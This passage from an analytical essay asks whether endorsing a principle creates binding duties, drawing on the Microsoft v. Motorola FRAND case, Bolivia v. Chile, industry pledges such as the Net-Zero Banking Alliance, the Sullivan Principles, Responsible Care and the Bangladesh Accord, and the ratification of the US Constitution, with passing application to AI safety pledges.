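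Motorola had made such promises to the ITU, for patents on a video standard, and to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), for patents on Wi-Fi. Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion for a federal appeals court in *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2015) describes what happened when Microsoft objected to the price. In October 2010 Motorola offered to license the patents for 2.25% of the selling price of each Xbox console or Windows computer that used them. Microsoft sued, arguing that the demand amounted to a refusal to license on reasonable terms. Motorola asked courts in Wisconsin and Germany to stop Microsoft from using the video patents, and asked a US trade agency to keep the Xbox out of the country. In response, Microsoft moved its European distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands.

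James Robart, the trial judge, ruled that Motorola's promises were contracts with the standards bodies. Microsoft had not signed them, but it could enforce them as a third-party beneficiary, someone a contract between others is meant to benefit. Neither body had a formula for the royalty, so in November 2012 Robart held a trial without a jury to work one out.

Robart imagined the bargain the two companies would have struck if both had taken the promise seriously. He considered what each of Motorola's fifteen video patents and eleven Wi-Fi patents added to the relevant standard, and what alternatives existed. He also looked at patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, and tripled the pools' rates to allow for the other benefits owners get from joining. Motorola pointed to its own past licences, some at close to 2.25%. Robart gave them little weight because they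 also covered other patents or had settled lawsuits.

| Patents | Robart's rate per unit | Reasonable range per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Video (H.264) | 0.555 cents | up to 16.389 cents |
| Wi-Fi (802.11) | 3.71 cents | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |

On a $200 console, 2.25% is $4.50. The two upper limits in the table add up to about 36 cents, less than a tenth of that. Robart's rates came to only about $1.8 million a year, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds Landmark FRAND Decision and Jury Verdict* (2015) by Orrick, a law firm that represented Apple in the case. Apple was an outside party with an interest in the outcome.

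A jury heard these rates as evidence of whether Motorola had broken its duty of good faith. Robart didn't impose a licence at them. Motorola could open with a high offer as long as a reasonable licence eventually followed, and asking for an injunction wasn't automatically a breach. But the jury could consider the size of the demand and the fact that Motorola had gone to court as soon as its twenty-day offers ran out. In September 2013 the jury unanimously awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, made up of $11.49 million for moving the distribution centre and $3.03 million in legal costs. The appeals court upheld the verdict in 2015.

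Motorola argued on appeal that it had never agreed to let a judge set the rates for this purpose without a jury. But its lawyer had told Robart in June 2012 that the two sides wanted the court to decide "all the material terms of the RAND license". Berzon held Motorola to this, so she didn't decide what would have happened if Motorola had insisted on a jury.

The case is a problem for the view that a principle binds only members who have also agreed on who will settle its terms. Motorola had promised licences on reasonable terms without naming anyone to set them, and a court set them anyway. The court could do so because the promise was a contract and the market for licences provided evidence of what "reasonable" meant. The view is easier to defend if members who make a contract are taken to accept the courts as deciders, even when the contract doesn't mention courts.

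### Bolivia, Chile and the limits of repetition

A party can endorse a principle for decades without creating any legal duty. Bolivia had more than 400 km of Pacific coast at independence in 1825, but lost it to Chile in a war that began in 1879. In a 1904 peace treaty, Bolivia recognised the territory as Chile's "absolutely and in perpetuity" in return for a railway to the sea and free passage for its trade, but it has wanted its own port ever since.

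Chile often said it was willing to discuss Bolivia's access to the Pacific. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (2018) quotes many of these statements. In 1920 a Chilean envoy said his country was ready to open new negotiations to satisfy Bolivia's wish for access, provided Chile won a planned vote on who would own two disputed provinces. The next year, its delegate told the League of Nations that the country had "never closed that door". In 1923 its foreign minister promised to consider Bolivian proposals.

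Bolivia sued Chile in 2013, asking only for a ruling that Chile had to negotiate in good faith about a port. The law firm Fietta lists Bolivia's grounds, which included agreements between the two countries, Chile's own declarations, its silence when it might have objected, estoppel, and the expectations it had raised. The Oman Observer's *World court sinks Bolivia bid for sea access via Chile* reported that the court rejected all of them by twelve votes to three.

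The main reason was that Chile had not shown an intention to bind itself. According to the minutes of the 1920 meeting, Bolivia's own foreign minister thought the declarations created no rights or obligations for either state. In February 1923 Chile's foreign minister wrote that his country would never recognise an obligation to provide a port in the territory it had gained in 1904. That April Chile's president told a newspaper that "legally, we have no commitment towards Bolivia", and in the same interview he promised to consider Bolivia's hopes generously.

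Bolivia's estoppel argument failed because Bolivia couldn't show that it had changed its position, to its own detriment, in reliance on what Chile had said. Bolivia also argued that the exchanges together created a duty even if none did so alone. The court disagreed, reasoning that combining statements that create no obligation doesn't create one.

This rule is sensible because governments would stop offering to talk if every offer created a duty to negotiate. But it means that a firm can endorse a safety principle at every summit for ten years and still owe nothing in law. The repetition may make a later refusal more embarrassing, but a court will still ask whether the firm ever meant to give others a claim against it.

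### What a judge looks for

| Case | Intention to be bound | Reliance | Who could claim | Standard for the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGA | Two signed contracts | PharmAthene lent $3 million | PharmAthene | The term sheet | $113 million plus interest |
| Walford | An oral promise during talks "subject to contract" | £700 of wasted expenses | The Walfords | None that the Lords accepted | £700 |
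| Motorola | Promises to two standards bodies | Microsoft used the standards in its products | Any firm that used the standards | Comparable royalties | $14.52 million |
| Bolivia v. Chile | None, and sometimes an express denial | None that the court accepted | Bolivia | Not needed | No duty to negotiate |

The first consideration is whether a firm intends to be bound, which it controls through the words it signs. "We intend to work towards" is close to what Chile said about a port, while "We will, and the other signatories may enforce this" is much closer to a contract. A firm can also do what Chile's president did and announce that it supports the aim while stating at the same time that it has no obligation to anyone.

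Reliance has a limited role. It can create a duty where no contract exists, as Bolivia hoped to show through estoppel, but parties with a contract don't need it. The trial judge found SIGA also liable because PharmAthene had relied on its promise. The Delaware Supreme Court threw out that finding because a contract already covered the promise (Justia, *Siga Technologies, Inc. v. Pharmathene, Inc.*, 2013). Where a pledge isn't part of a contract, a rival would benefit from keeping records of what it gave up. A rival that postponed a model for six months because D promised to do the same has a better claim than one that was running late anyway.

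It is especially hard to identify a beneficiary who can sue over a safety pledge. Motorola made its promise to standards bodies, but the beneficiaries were clearly the companies that built products to the standard. A promise to protect the public from dangerous AI benefits everybody, so a court may well ask why any one person should be able to sue over it. The members can solve this by naming who may enforce the pledge, such as the other signatories, an auditor or a group of employees.

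The firms also need a standard that somebody can apply. Robart could apply the word "reasonable" because manufacturers and patent owners had been agreeing on royalties for years. Nobody has a comparable record of how much a company should slow down when its safeguards lag. Until one exists, the firms would have to set their own figures or choose someone who knows the subject to decide. They could also use arbitrators, as clothing brands and unions did in the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety.

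Even a member with a clear legal duty may only have to pay damages for breaking it. The Delaware trial judge declined to order SIGA to carry out its promise because the court would have had to supervise the negotiations. A judge would probably be at least as reluctant to supervise how fast a company trains its models. The $14.52 million that Motorola owed would hardly deter a firm that expected to earn billions by going ahead. Members who want the threat of damages to keep a dissenter to the commitment would therefore have to agree on a much larger sum when they sign.

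## Industry pledges whose terms were tightened after firms had joined

The history of a pledge can help to decide between the four views, because they lead to different answers to four questions.

- Does endorsement change what members do before any of them leaves? Sceptics expect members to act much as they would have done without the pledge.
- Who decides what the principle requires? If only an agreed procedure can bind a dissenter, members that never chose one will each keep to their own reading.
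- What does leaving cost? Entrapment works only if a member loses something by going back on its own words, and in the exit model the loss has to last.
- Does anybody use the delay, by passing a law or setting up inspections before the pledge collapses?

Firms' behavior can't establish whether endorsement creates a duty, since firms can neglect duties they have. But the record does show what firms promised and whether the promise covered the terms they later rejected.

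Banks, American companies in apartheid South Africa, US chemical makers and clothing brands each signed up to a broad aim and later faced more demanding terms.

### Banks and net zero

Forty-three banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021, according to Trellis' *With a key alliance in limbo, banks are risking ‘zombie’ net-zero targets* (2025). Each promised to align its lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. Net zero means that the world adds no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes.

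The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's pledge set deadlines from the start. A member had 18 months to set its first targets for 2030, three years to set targets for most of nine high-emission sectors, and four years to have an outside body check its targets. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) describes the pledge as one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks. The alliance could remove a bank that failed to report its progress, but it was unclear what would happen to one that reported missing its targets.

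The pledge also left open whether a bank working towards net zero could finance a new oilfield. A month after the launch, the International Energy Agency published a route to net zero that ruled out new fossil-fuel exploration. Leading members preferred the UN climate science panel's route, which did not rule it out.

In June 2022 Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that reviews net-zero pledges, tried to settle the matter by telling all members to phase out "unabated" fossil fuels, those burned without capturing the emissions. The alliance belonged to the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ), which required every alliance under it to partner with the campaign. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, chaired GFANZ with Michael Bloomberg. For investors, the new terms meant restricting new fossil-fuel projects and accepting "no new coal projects", as Jessop and Wilkes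 reported for Reuters. Existing members had until 15 June 2023 to comply, according to Linklaters' *GFANZ and UN Race to Zero announce transition plan guidance* (2022).

Race to Zero maintained that it was only making explicit a standard it had always upheld, according to edie's *Race to Zero toughens up membership criteria*. Dworkin made the same kind of argument about the US Constitution. The argument is strong for the phase-out, since the world can't reach net zero while banks keep financing unabated coal and oil on the present scale. It is weaker for an immediate stop to new projects, because there are several routes to net zero and the banks could point to a respectable one that doesn't require such a stop.

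In September 2022 people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America were threatening to leave. Carney later told British MPs that no institution had "indicated to me any decision" to leave, according to American Banker's *Carney addresses 'tension' after bankers balked at CO2 proposal*. Both accounts may be true, since the banks could have threatened to leave without having decided to. Carney also conceded that the guidance "had to be adjusted".

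Race to Zero rewrote its criteria to say that members must find their own route to the goal. In October Tracey McDermott, the banking alliance's chair, assured its 119 members that the campaign could not impose requirements on them, and that the alliance's guidelines could be changed only through its own procedures. The Oxford researcher Ben Caldecott, quoted in American Banker's *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions*, saw a difficulty because the alliance belonged to GFANZ, which still required its members to be part of Race to Zero. GFANZ soon dropped that requirement. *Mark Carney-led grouping drops U.N. climate initiative requirement* (Binnie and Kerber, 2022) reported that alliances were now "encouraged, but not required" to take part.

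The banks had joined an alliance that partnered with Race to Zero, but they had not clearly agreed that the campaign could rewrite their duties. The campaign's experts had published an *Interpretation Guide* (2022) to the criteria, but they could not make a bank follow it. A few large members objected, and the new terms lasted about four months.

Entrapment had some effect on what the banks said, but much less on what they accepted. All three objected to one way of reaching net zero but did not publicly renounce the goal, as a dissenter that has praised the principle is likely to do.

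### What members did with their loans

The pledge seems to have changed lending very little while the banks were members. Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's confidential records on banks based in the euro area. One set, a loan register, lists loans to euro-area firms from 2018 to 2023, and another gives each bank's worldwide lending by sector. The second matters because most of these banks' lending to mining (which here includes oil and gas) goes to firms outside the euro area. Of the 331 banking groups in the loan register, 34 had joined the alliance.

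The researchers compared the change in a member bank's lending to its targeted sectors after it joined with the change in its lending to other sectors. They compared that difference with the same difference at banks that hadn't joined. In the strictest version, they used only firms that borrowed from more than one bank, to distinguish a bank's decision to cut off a firm from a fall in the firm's demand for loans.

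The comparison with other banks is necessary to tell whether members made a special effort. In an earlier draft, Sastry and colleagues found that members had reduced lending to their targeted sectors by about 20%, but they found no evidence of such an effort after accounting for what other banks had done.

The estimates rule out, with 95% confidence, that joining led a bank to cut its lending to targeted sectors by more than about 2.6%, or its lending to mining by more than 4%. Members did not charge polluting firms noticeably more, and their financing of renewable power did not speed up after they joined. Members could have kept lending to polluters but pressed them to change, so the researchers also looked at the borrowers. Firms whose main lender had joined were no more likely to set a climate target. Among 844 firms with officially verified emissions, those that borrowed mainly from members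 did not cut their emissions significantly more than the others.

Joining improved a bank's reputation. Its overall rating from MSCI, which scores companies on environmental, social and governance matters, rose by more than half a notch on average.

The study has weaknesses, and Rachedi (2025) sets out several of them in a discussion of *Business as Usual*. Members averaged about €446 billion in assets and other banks about €30 billion, so the pandemic and other events may have affected the two groups differently. Different drafts and tables give the number of members as 34, 44 or 53. Banks also joined at different times, which can bias this kind of estimate. Lending to mining fell as a share of both groups' loans, so perhaps banks were becoming greener whether or not they had signed.

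Even under the last possibility, the pledge itself would have had little effect unless non-members were copying members. The data could hide a large effect if, without the pledge, members would have increased their lending to polluters much faster than other banks did. That seems unlikely for mining, because the two groups' lending had moved similarly before the alliance existed. The more serious limits are that the data end in 2023, seven years before the first targets fall due, and leave out the American banks that threatened to quit.

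### Why the banks left

Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024 and January 2025. Canada's six largest banks followed by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025). In April the remaining members voted to drop the rule that targets had to aim strictly at limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway. On 3 October the alliance announced that its members had voted to end it, as Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) reported.

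The timing of the departures makes it hard to blame the alliance's terms. The banks had defeated the stricter terms in 2022, and the guidelines had favoured independent targets since March 2024. If the terms had been the main problem, loosening them further in April 2025 should have persuaded some of the European banks to stay.

Membership had meanwhile become politically risky. In June 2024 Republicans in the House of Representatives attacked what they called "decarbonization collusion". Donald Trump won the presidency that November, and the following January the attorney general of Texas threatened banks over their environmental commitments. Competitors that jointly refuse to lend to an industry may break antitrust law, but a bank that makes the same decision alone faces much less legal risk.

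Trellis found that, as of September 2025, every bank that had left except Wells Fargo appeared to be maintaining its own net-zero pledge. This supports the explanation that the banks left because the shared commitment carried legal risk.

Quentin Aubineau of BankTrack, a campaign group, thinks politics was only a pretext, and points out that the first banks to leave were also among the biggest lenders to fossil-fuel companies. His objection is fair, because big American banks had both the most lending to protect and the most hostile politicians to face, and either could explain why they left first. The two causes also overlap. The Financial Times had linked the 2022 threats to legal risks, and an agreed ban on new coal is easier to attack as collusion than a shared aim for 2050. Stricter terms therefore increased the banks' exposure to antitrust claims even before the politics changed.

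Banks resisted the terms in 2022 because they disliked them, but politics better explains why they left in 2024. By then the terms required so little that the departures probably do not prove banks found them unacceptable.

A target that a bank retains may not constrain it much either. Todd Cort of Yale worries about "zombie targets", which officially remain in place while nobody works towards them. The Transition Pathway Initiative's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* assessed 36 large banks. Most of those that had updated their policies had weakened their disclosures in areas such as net-zero commitments.

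Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left the alliance in April 2025 because the terms had become too weak. Its chief economist explained in Stegeman (2025), *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, that the bank was responding directly to the majority's vote to lower the alliance's ambition. Triodos could easily have stayed, since the looser rules still allowed it to hold itself to stricter ones. But its membership would have lent credibility to a standard it thought too low, and would no longer have set it apart from banks that did less. Weak terms can therefore drive out the members that care most about the principle, and a count of departures does not distinguish Triodos's reason for leaving from Goldman Sachs's.

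The alliance used an accepted procedure to change its guidelines, but any member that lost the vote could leave. A bank gave up little by leaving, because it could keep its own target and much of the credit for having one. After four and a half years, only a set of guidelines on target-setting survived, which any bank may use or ignore.

### American companies under apartheid

In March 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister who sat on the board of General Motors, launched a code of conduct for US companies in South Africa. Twelve firms signed at first. The original six points were mostly about the workplace (*The Sullivan Principles*, 1977, reproduced by Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte). Companies were to desegregate their canteens and toilets, pay equal wages for equal work, and train and promote black staff. The last point was to improve employees' housing, schooling and health.

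Sullivan then expanded the code several times, in what he called amplifications. The first came in 1978, and the fourth is dated 8 November 1984. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* dates to 1985 an amplification that required companies to "work to eliminate laws and customs which impede social and political justice." A firm that had promised to integrate its canteen now had to oppose the laws of the country it worked in. Sullivan could argue that no workplace is truly equal under apartheid, but few signatories in 1977 can have thought they were promising to oppose those laws.

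Signatories of the code also came to face much closer checking than firms under the other self-run pledges. They paid $1,200 to $8,400 a year, depending on their sales, and filled in a long questionnaire. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded them on their answers, and the grades were public. The *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category* for October 1985 puts IBM, General Motors, Exxon and Citicorp among the companies "making good progress".

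| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| March 1977 | 12 |
| Spring 1978 | At least 61 |
| 1982 | 146 |
| 1983 | 30 of the 146 dropped from the list |
| 1985 | Nearly 150 |
| 1993 | 50 |

The count for 1978 comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Text of the Corporation Statement*, and those for 1982 and 1993 come from *Stampeding toward the Exit*, a study of the companies' withdrawal. The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* says that in 1983 some firms did not report because they could not justify the time and money, and others refused to pay the fee, which they called "low-grade blackmail". Heritage, a conservative think tank, opposed making the code compulsory, so it had reason to stress the burden. But its account suggests that these firms objected more to the time and money needed to prove compliance than to any new duty.

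Companies kept signing despite the political duties. The Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid* reports that 20 to 25 signed in the months after October 1984, compared with nine the year before. These figures are consistent, since 146 less 30, plus 9, plus 20 to 25, gives 145 to 150. *Stampeding toward the Exit* describes a perceptible decline from 1983 to 1986, so the recovery may have been short, or the two sources may count differently.

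D. Reid Weedon of Arthur D. Little thought companies were signing because of all the bills before Congress. If he was right, the code became more attractive even as it became stricter, because the alternative to signing was getting worse. Staying out also had other drawbacks. Investment publications cited the grades, and Heritage complained that life had become unpleasant for companies that failed or dropped out.

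In a letter published with *The (Sullivan) Statement of Principles* (1984), Sullivan asked Congress to make his principles mandatory, with penalties that included the loss of government contracts. In 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto, which required larger American employers in South Africa to follow a similar code. People had used the time the voluntary pledge gave them to secure a binding one, though the code's critics believed it had also delayed tougher sanctions.

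The fall to 50 signatories by 1993 is weak evidence of dissent. From 1987, when Sullivan himself gave up on the code and called on companies to leave South Africa, many signatories sold or closed their businesses there. They left the code because they had left the country, some of them out of the same opposition to apartheid that had led to the code.

It is harder to establish whether the code changed conduct. Christopher Beirn, a consultant who advised multinationals on South Africa, called the code essential and wrote in the Los Angeles Times that its "increasingly strict application" had made many of them adopt much higher standards (Beirn 1986). He knew the companies well, but he also made his living from them. The signatories' grades can't settle the question because they don't show how the same firms would have performed had they not signed.

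### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

Researchers have studied that question more closely in the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

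*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the ten guiding principles and six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no performance targets. A member had to work on reducing waste, for instance, but chose its own target, and could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm graded itself once a year. A director of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

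King and Lenox used US government records of toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type. They could then tell whether a company's plants were cleaner or dirtier than similar ones.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members in a simple comparison that allowed for size and other traits. In a comparison of only how companies changed as they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the programme had not helped.

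Responsible Care attracted firms with problems to hide, or at least to fix. A pledge that is easy to join and hard to fail can attract such firms because outsiders can't tell the good members from the bad. Von Stein found the opposite kind of selection at the IMF, where the countries most willing to comply were the ones that signed.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought these results were hard to interpret. Few plants changed status, so the more careful comparison relied on few cases, and firms may have joined because they expected pollution to be difficult to cut. Their own study covers 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. To account for differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they used facts about a company's other plants. For example, if local politics in New Jersey push Dow Chemical towards joining, its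 Louisiana plant joins too, for a reason unrelated to Louisiana.

The study found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside the programme, enough to offset about a year of the industry's normal reductions. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper for a company to clean up another. That is doubtful for a firm with one engineering department, but the assumption held up in the study's own tests. Two studies with different methods agree that the programme did not cut pollution, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

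The terms became stricter after the periods the two studies cover. The association's spokesman told Duke University's student newspaper that by October 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The two studies therefore show what happened when firms assessed their own compliance. They don't test whether outside checks improved results, and neither measures accidents, which had prompted the original programme.

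### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,000 people, most of them garment workers. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is dated less than three weeks later. Forty clothing brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions signed at first, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015 the number of brands had reached 220.

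The signatories committed themselves to an industry in which "no worker needs to fear fires, building collapses" or other preventable accidents. They left much of the detail until after signing. They then had 45 days to agree on a plan, and an independent inspector would decide which repairs each factory needed. A brand therefore knew when it signed that the inspector would examine its suppliers' factories, but not whether those factories lacked fire doors or were about to collapse.

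Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines and, after warnings, stop buying from those that refused. It also had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable. For the first two years, it had to keep ordering as much from its main factories as before, as long as that made commercial sense, so it could not easily escape the terms by moving production to another country.

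A committee of three union representatives, three company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, would settle disputes by majority vote within 21 days. Either party could then appeal to private arbitrators, whose decision would be binding. The unions could enforce that decision in the courts of a brand's home country.

The unions used this clause twice, bringing cases against two global brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague in July and October 2016. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers finish repairs on time nor negotiated prices that would pay for the work, according to IndustriALL, one of the two federations. The brands replied that the tribunal couldn't hear the claims. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that the unions had met the agreement's conditions for arbitration and that the cases could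 go ahead.

Both brands settled within five months, before the hearing due in March 2018. IndustriALL announced that one had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The tribunal closed the cases that July, after both brands had met their settlement terms (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties*, 2018). Because the brands settled, no tribunal decided whether they had broken the agreement. They remained anonymous, so the pressure on them came much more from the prospect of an enforceable award than from public shame.

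The agreement ran for five years, and no brand had to sign its successor. The 2018 version covered more kinds of factory and referred to workers' freedom to join a union. When it took effect in June, 176 companies had signed, down from more than 220, and Abercrombie & Fitch was among those missing, according to Just Style. The unions accused brands that stayed out of "getting a free ride", because they could still buy from factories that others had paid to make safe.

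But early counts exaggerate such losses. The 2018 version eventually had more than 190 signatories. Only 77 brands had signed the next version by the start of September 2021, but 147 had by mid-December, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord*. That version kept the legal enforcement. By September 2026, 300 brands and retailers had signed the international agreement, which now also has a programme in Pakistan.

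Screening partly explains this success. Gap took part in talks about an earlier binding agreement but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own programme, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. But screening doesn't explain why a brand that had already joined agreed to pay $2.3 million only after the unions took it to arbitration.

### How the four pledges differ

| Pledge | Principle | Later terms | Dissenters | Response | Outcome |
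|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-zero banking | Net-zero lending by 2050 | Phase out unabated fossil fuels | Large US banks; later Triodos, over weaker terms | Campaign softened its wording; umbrella group dropped the requirement | Six large US banks left around the end of 2024; alliance closed in October 2025 |
| Sullivan Principles | Equal treatment at work | Fees, audits and opposition to apartheid laws | Firms that would not report or pay | 30 removed from the list in 1983 | Nearly 150 members in 1985; 50 in 1993, after many had left the country |
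| Responsible Care | Better health, safety and environmental performance | Outside verification by 2002 | Few in the open; weak performers stayed in | Offers of help and no expulsions, at least until 2000 | No measurable cut in pollution up to 2001 |
| Bangladesh Accord | Safe garment factories | Repairs and deadlines from an inspector | Two brands in arbitration; some that did not renew | Legal claims, then settlements | Three renewals; 300 brands by September 2026 |

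Unlike the other pledges, the Accord was signed by unions as well as firms, so the unions could complain if a brand fell short. They had members in danger and gained nothing by letting a brand off. The banks and chemical makers had only one another to enforce their pledges, and each firm had reason to hope that the others would be lenient with it. Sullivan's code falls in between, because outsiders graded the firms but could not make them improve.

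The Accord may also have been easier to accept because it was cheap. No brand had to contribute more than $500,000 a year to the inspection programme, and suppliers could bear much of the cost of repairs. A rule that stopped a large bank from financing oil would have cost it far more. If, as Downs and colleagues argue, enforcement has to be stronger when members give up more, the same clause might have failed in banking or kept most banks from signing.

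### Telling constraint from screening

Suppose six of ten firms would cut their pollution by 10% a year with or without a pledge, and the other four would not cut it at all. If the six sign a pledge to pollute less, members' annual cuts are 10 percentage points larger than non-members', although the pledge has changed nothing. Now suppose the members raise the required cut to 15%. If three firms meet it while the other three leave and keep cutting by 10%, the new terms seem to have increased the annual cuts of those that stayed by 5 points.

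Stricter terms are thus useful to researchers as well as to the public, because they ask members for something they weren't already doing. But the three that stayed may have been planning a 15% cut anyway. To rule that out, researchers would need:

- each firm's conduct for several years before it joined and before the terms changed;
- the same figures for firms that refused to join, and for those that left, after they had gone;
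- budgets and investment plans that firms drew up before they knew the new terms;
- some event that made membership cheaper or dearer for certain firms, for reasons unrelated to how much they cared about the principle.

The last item is the hardest to find. Rachedi suggests using the environmental leanings of a bank's directors to predict whether it joins. But directors who care about the climate may also steer loans away from coal whether or not the bank joins, and the estimated effect of the pledge would then include their influence.

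The end of the banking alliance offers a better test of whether the pledge constrained its members, because the shared commitment ended on the same day in October 2025 for every bank still in it, keen or reluctant. The European Central Bank's loan records could show whether former members then increased their lending to fossil-fuel companies faster than banks that had never joined. If they did, the alliance had been restraining their lending. If nothing changed, either the alliance had never constrained them or their own targets were now limiting their lending. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by studying banks that later dropped their targets.

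Bangladesh could provide a similar test, because the Accord published its inspection reports. Researchers could compare repairs at factories whose buyers renewed in 2018 with repairs at factories whose buyers did not. They would have to leave out factories that supplied both kinds of buyer, since inspections would continue if even one buyer renewed.

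## Federations agreed in principle before their constitutions were written

Politicians in the United States, Australia, the West Indies and East Africa endorsed union before anyone had written a constitution for it. They had much more reason to worry about the terms than banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which could leave without giving up much, because a state that joins a federation hands over its customs duties, its defence and the final say on many of its laws. The American and Australian federations survive, the West Indian one lasted four years, and the East African one was never formed.

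### The United States

In May 1787 delegates from the American states met in Philadelphia. Under the existing Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and any change to the Articles needed the consent of all thirteen states. On 30 May, before settling any details, the delegates voted that "a national government ought to be established", with a supreme legislature, executive and judiciary. In *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, the Virginia delegate James Madison recorded six states in favour and Connecticut against. New York was divided, with Alexander Hamilton in favour and Robert Yates against.

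The delegates knew the resolution was vague. When Charles Pinckney asked whether its sponsor, Edmund Randolph, meant to abolish the state governments, Randolph replied that he meant only to introduce the specific proposals that would follow. George Read of Delaware tried to substitute the milder phrase "a more effective government", but his motion failed in a four-to-four tie among the states.

Delaware then voted for the national government, but objected to one of its terms the same day. When Madison proposed ending the states' equal votes in the legislature, Read warned that Delaware had forbidden its delegates to accept such a change and that they might have to leave. The others postponed the question, confident that they would get their way later. In July the convention compromised by giving the states seats by population in one house and equal votes in the other. In December Delaware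 became the first state to ratify the Constitution, without a single vote against. Its delegates had meant both their endorsement of a national government and their threat to leave over its terms.

Yates and John Lansing, also from New York, did walk out on 10 July, but neither had endorsed the principle. Yates had voted against it, and Lansing had missed the vote, reaching Philadelphia only on 1 June, as Yates mentions in a letter of that date, *Robert Yates to Abraham Yates*. They told their governor in *Reasons of Dissent from the Proposed Constitution* (1787) that they would have been "equally opposed to any system, however modified" that consolidated the states under one government.

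They also argued that New York had sent them only to revise the Articles, so they had no power to commit the state to anything so different. This was a good point, and a company could make it too if its chief executive signed a pledge without asking the board. The convention responded by asking each state to elect a new body to accept or reject the finished text.

### New York asks for a way out

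The Constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Ten had ratified by the end of June 1788, while New York's convention was still debating. Madison wrote in his *Letter to Thomas Jefferson* (published by Teaching American History) that two thirds of the convention's members had come determined to reject the Constitution and were "still opposed to it in their hearts". But he thought the number of states that had already ratified, New York's location and its hope of keeping the federal capital were powerful arguments for joining.

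The opponents sought a compromise in which New York would ratify but keep the right to withdraw if the other states did not take up its amendments within a certain time. Hamilton asked Madison whether this would work. Madison replied in *James Madison to Alexander Hamilton* (1788) that a conditional ratification would not make New York a member. "Compacts must be reciprocal", he wrote, and the Constitution required adoption "in toto, and for ever", as the other states had adopted it. New York was asking to keep a right to leave while the other states were bound permanently.

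On 23 July the New York convention voted 31 to 29 to replace "on condition" with "in full confidence" in its ratification, according to debate records quoted in the elektratig blog post *Conditional Ratification V* (2007). Melancton Smith, who had proposed a form of conditional ratification a week earlier, voted for the change. Lansing tried again the next day, proposing a right to withdraw after a certain number of years. Hamilton replied by reading Madison's letter aloud, according to *Conditional Ratification VI* (2007), which cites the work of the legal scholar Akhil Amar. Lansing's proposal failed, and New York ratified on 26 July by 30 votes to 27.

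New York's opponents thus stopped insisting on amendments as a condition of ratification and instead expected them to follow. Supporters had already used the same method in Massachusetts, where they promised to recommend amendments after ratification. In a letter that Madison passed on in *James Madison to George Washington, Feb. 3rd, 1788*, one supporter hoped that "recommendatory only" amendments would bring a majority of 12 or 15, and the actual majority was 19.

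The Federalists kept their promise to amend the Constitution, but they chose the amendments. Madison steered a set of them through Congress in 1789, and ten, the Bill of Rights, took effect in 1791. These protected individual liberties but did not restrict the federal power to tax, which many opponents had feared most. A member that joins because it was promised revised terms should expect the majority to choose the revisions.

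Madison's letter dealt with how a state could join, but Americans went on disagreeing about whether a state that had ratified unconditionally could leave. Eleven Southern states tried to in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government defeated them in a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The war had settled the question in practice by the time the Supreme Court ruled, in *Texas v. White* (1869), that Texas had never legally left and that a state could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States".

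### Australia

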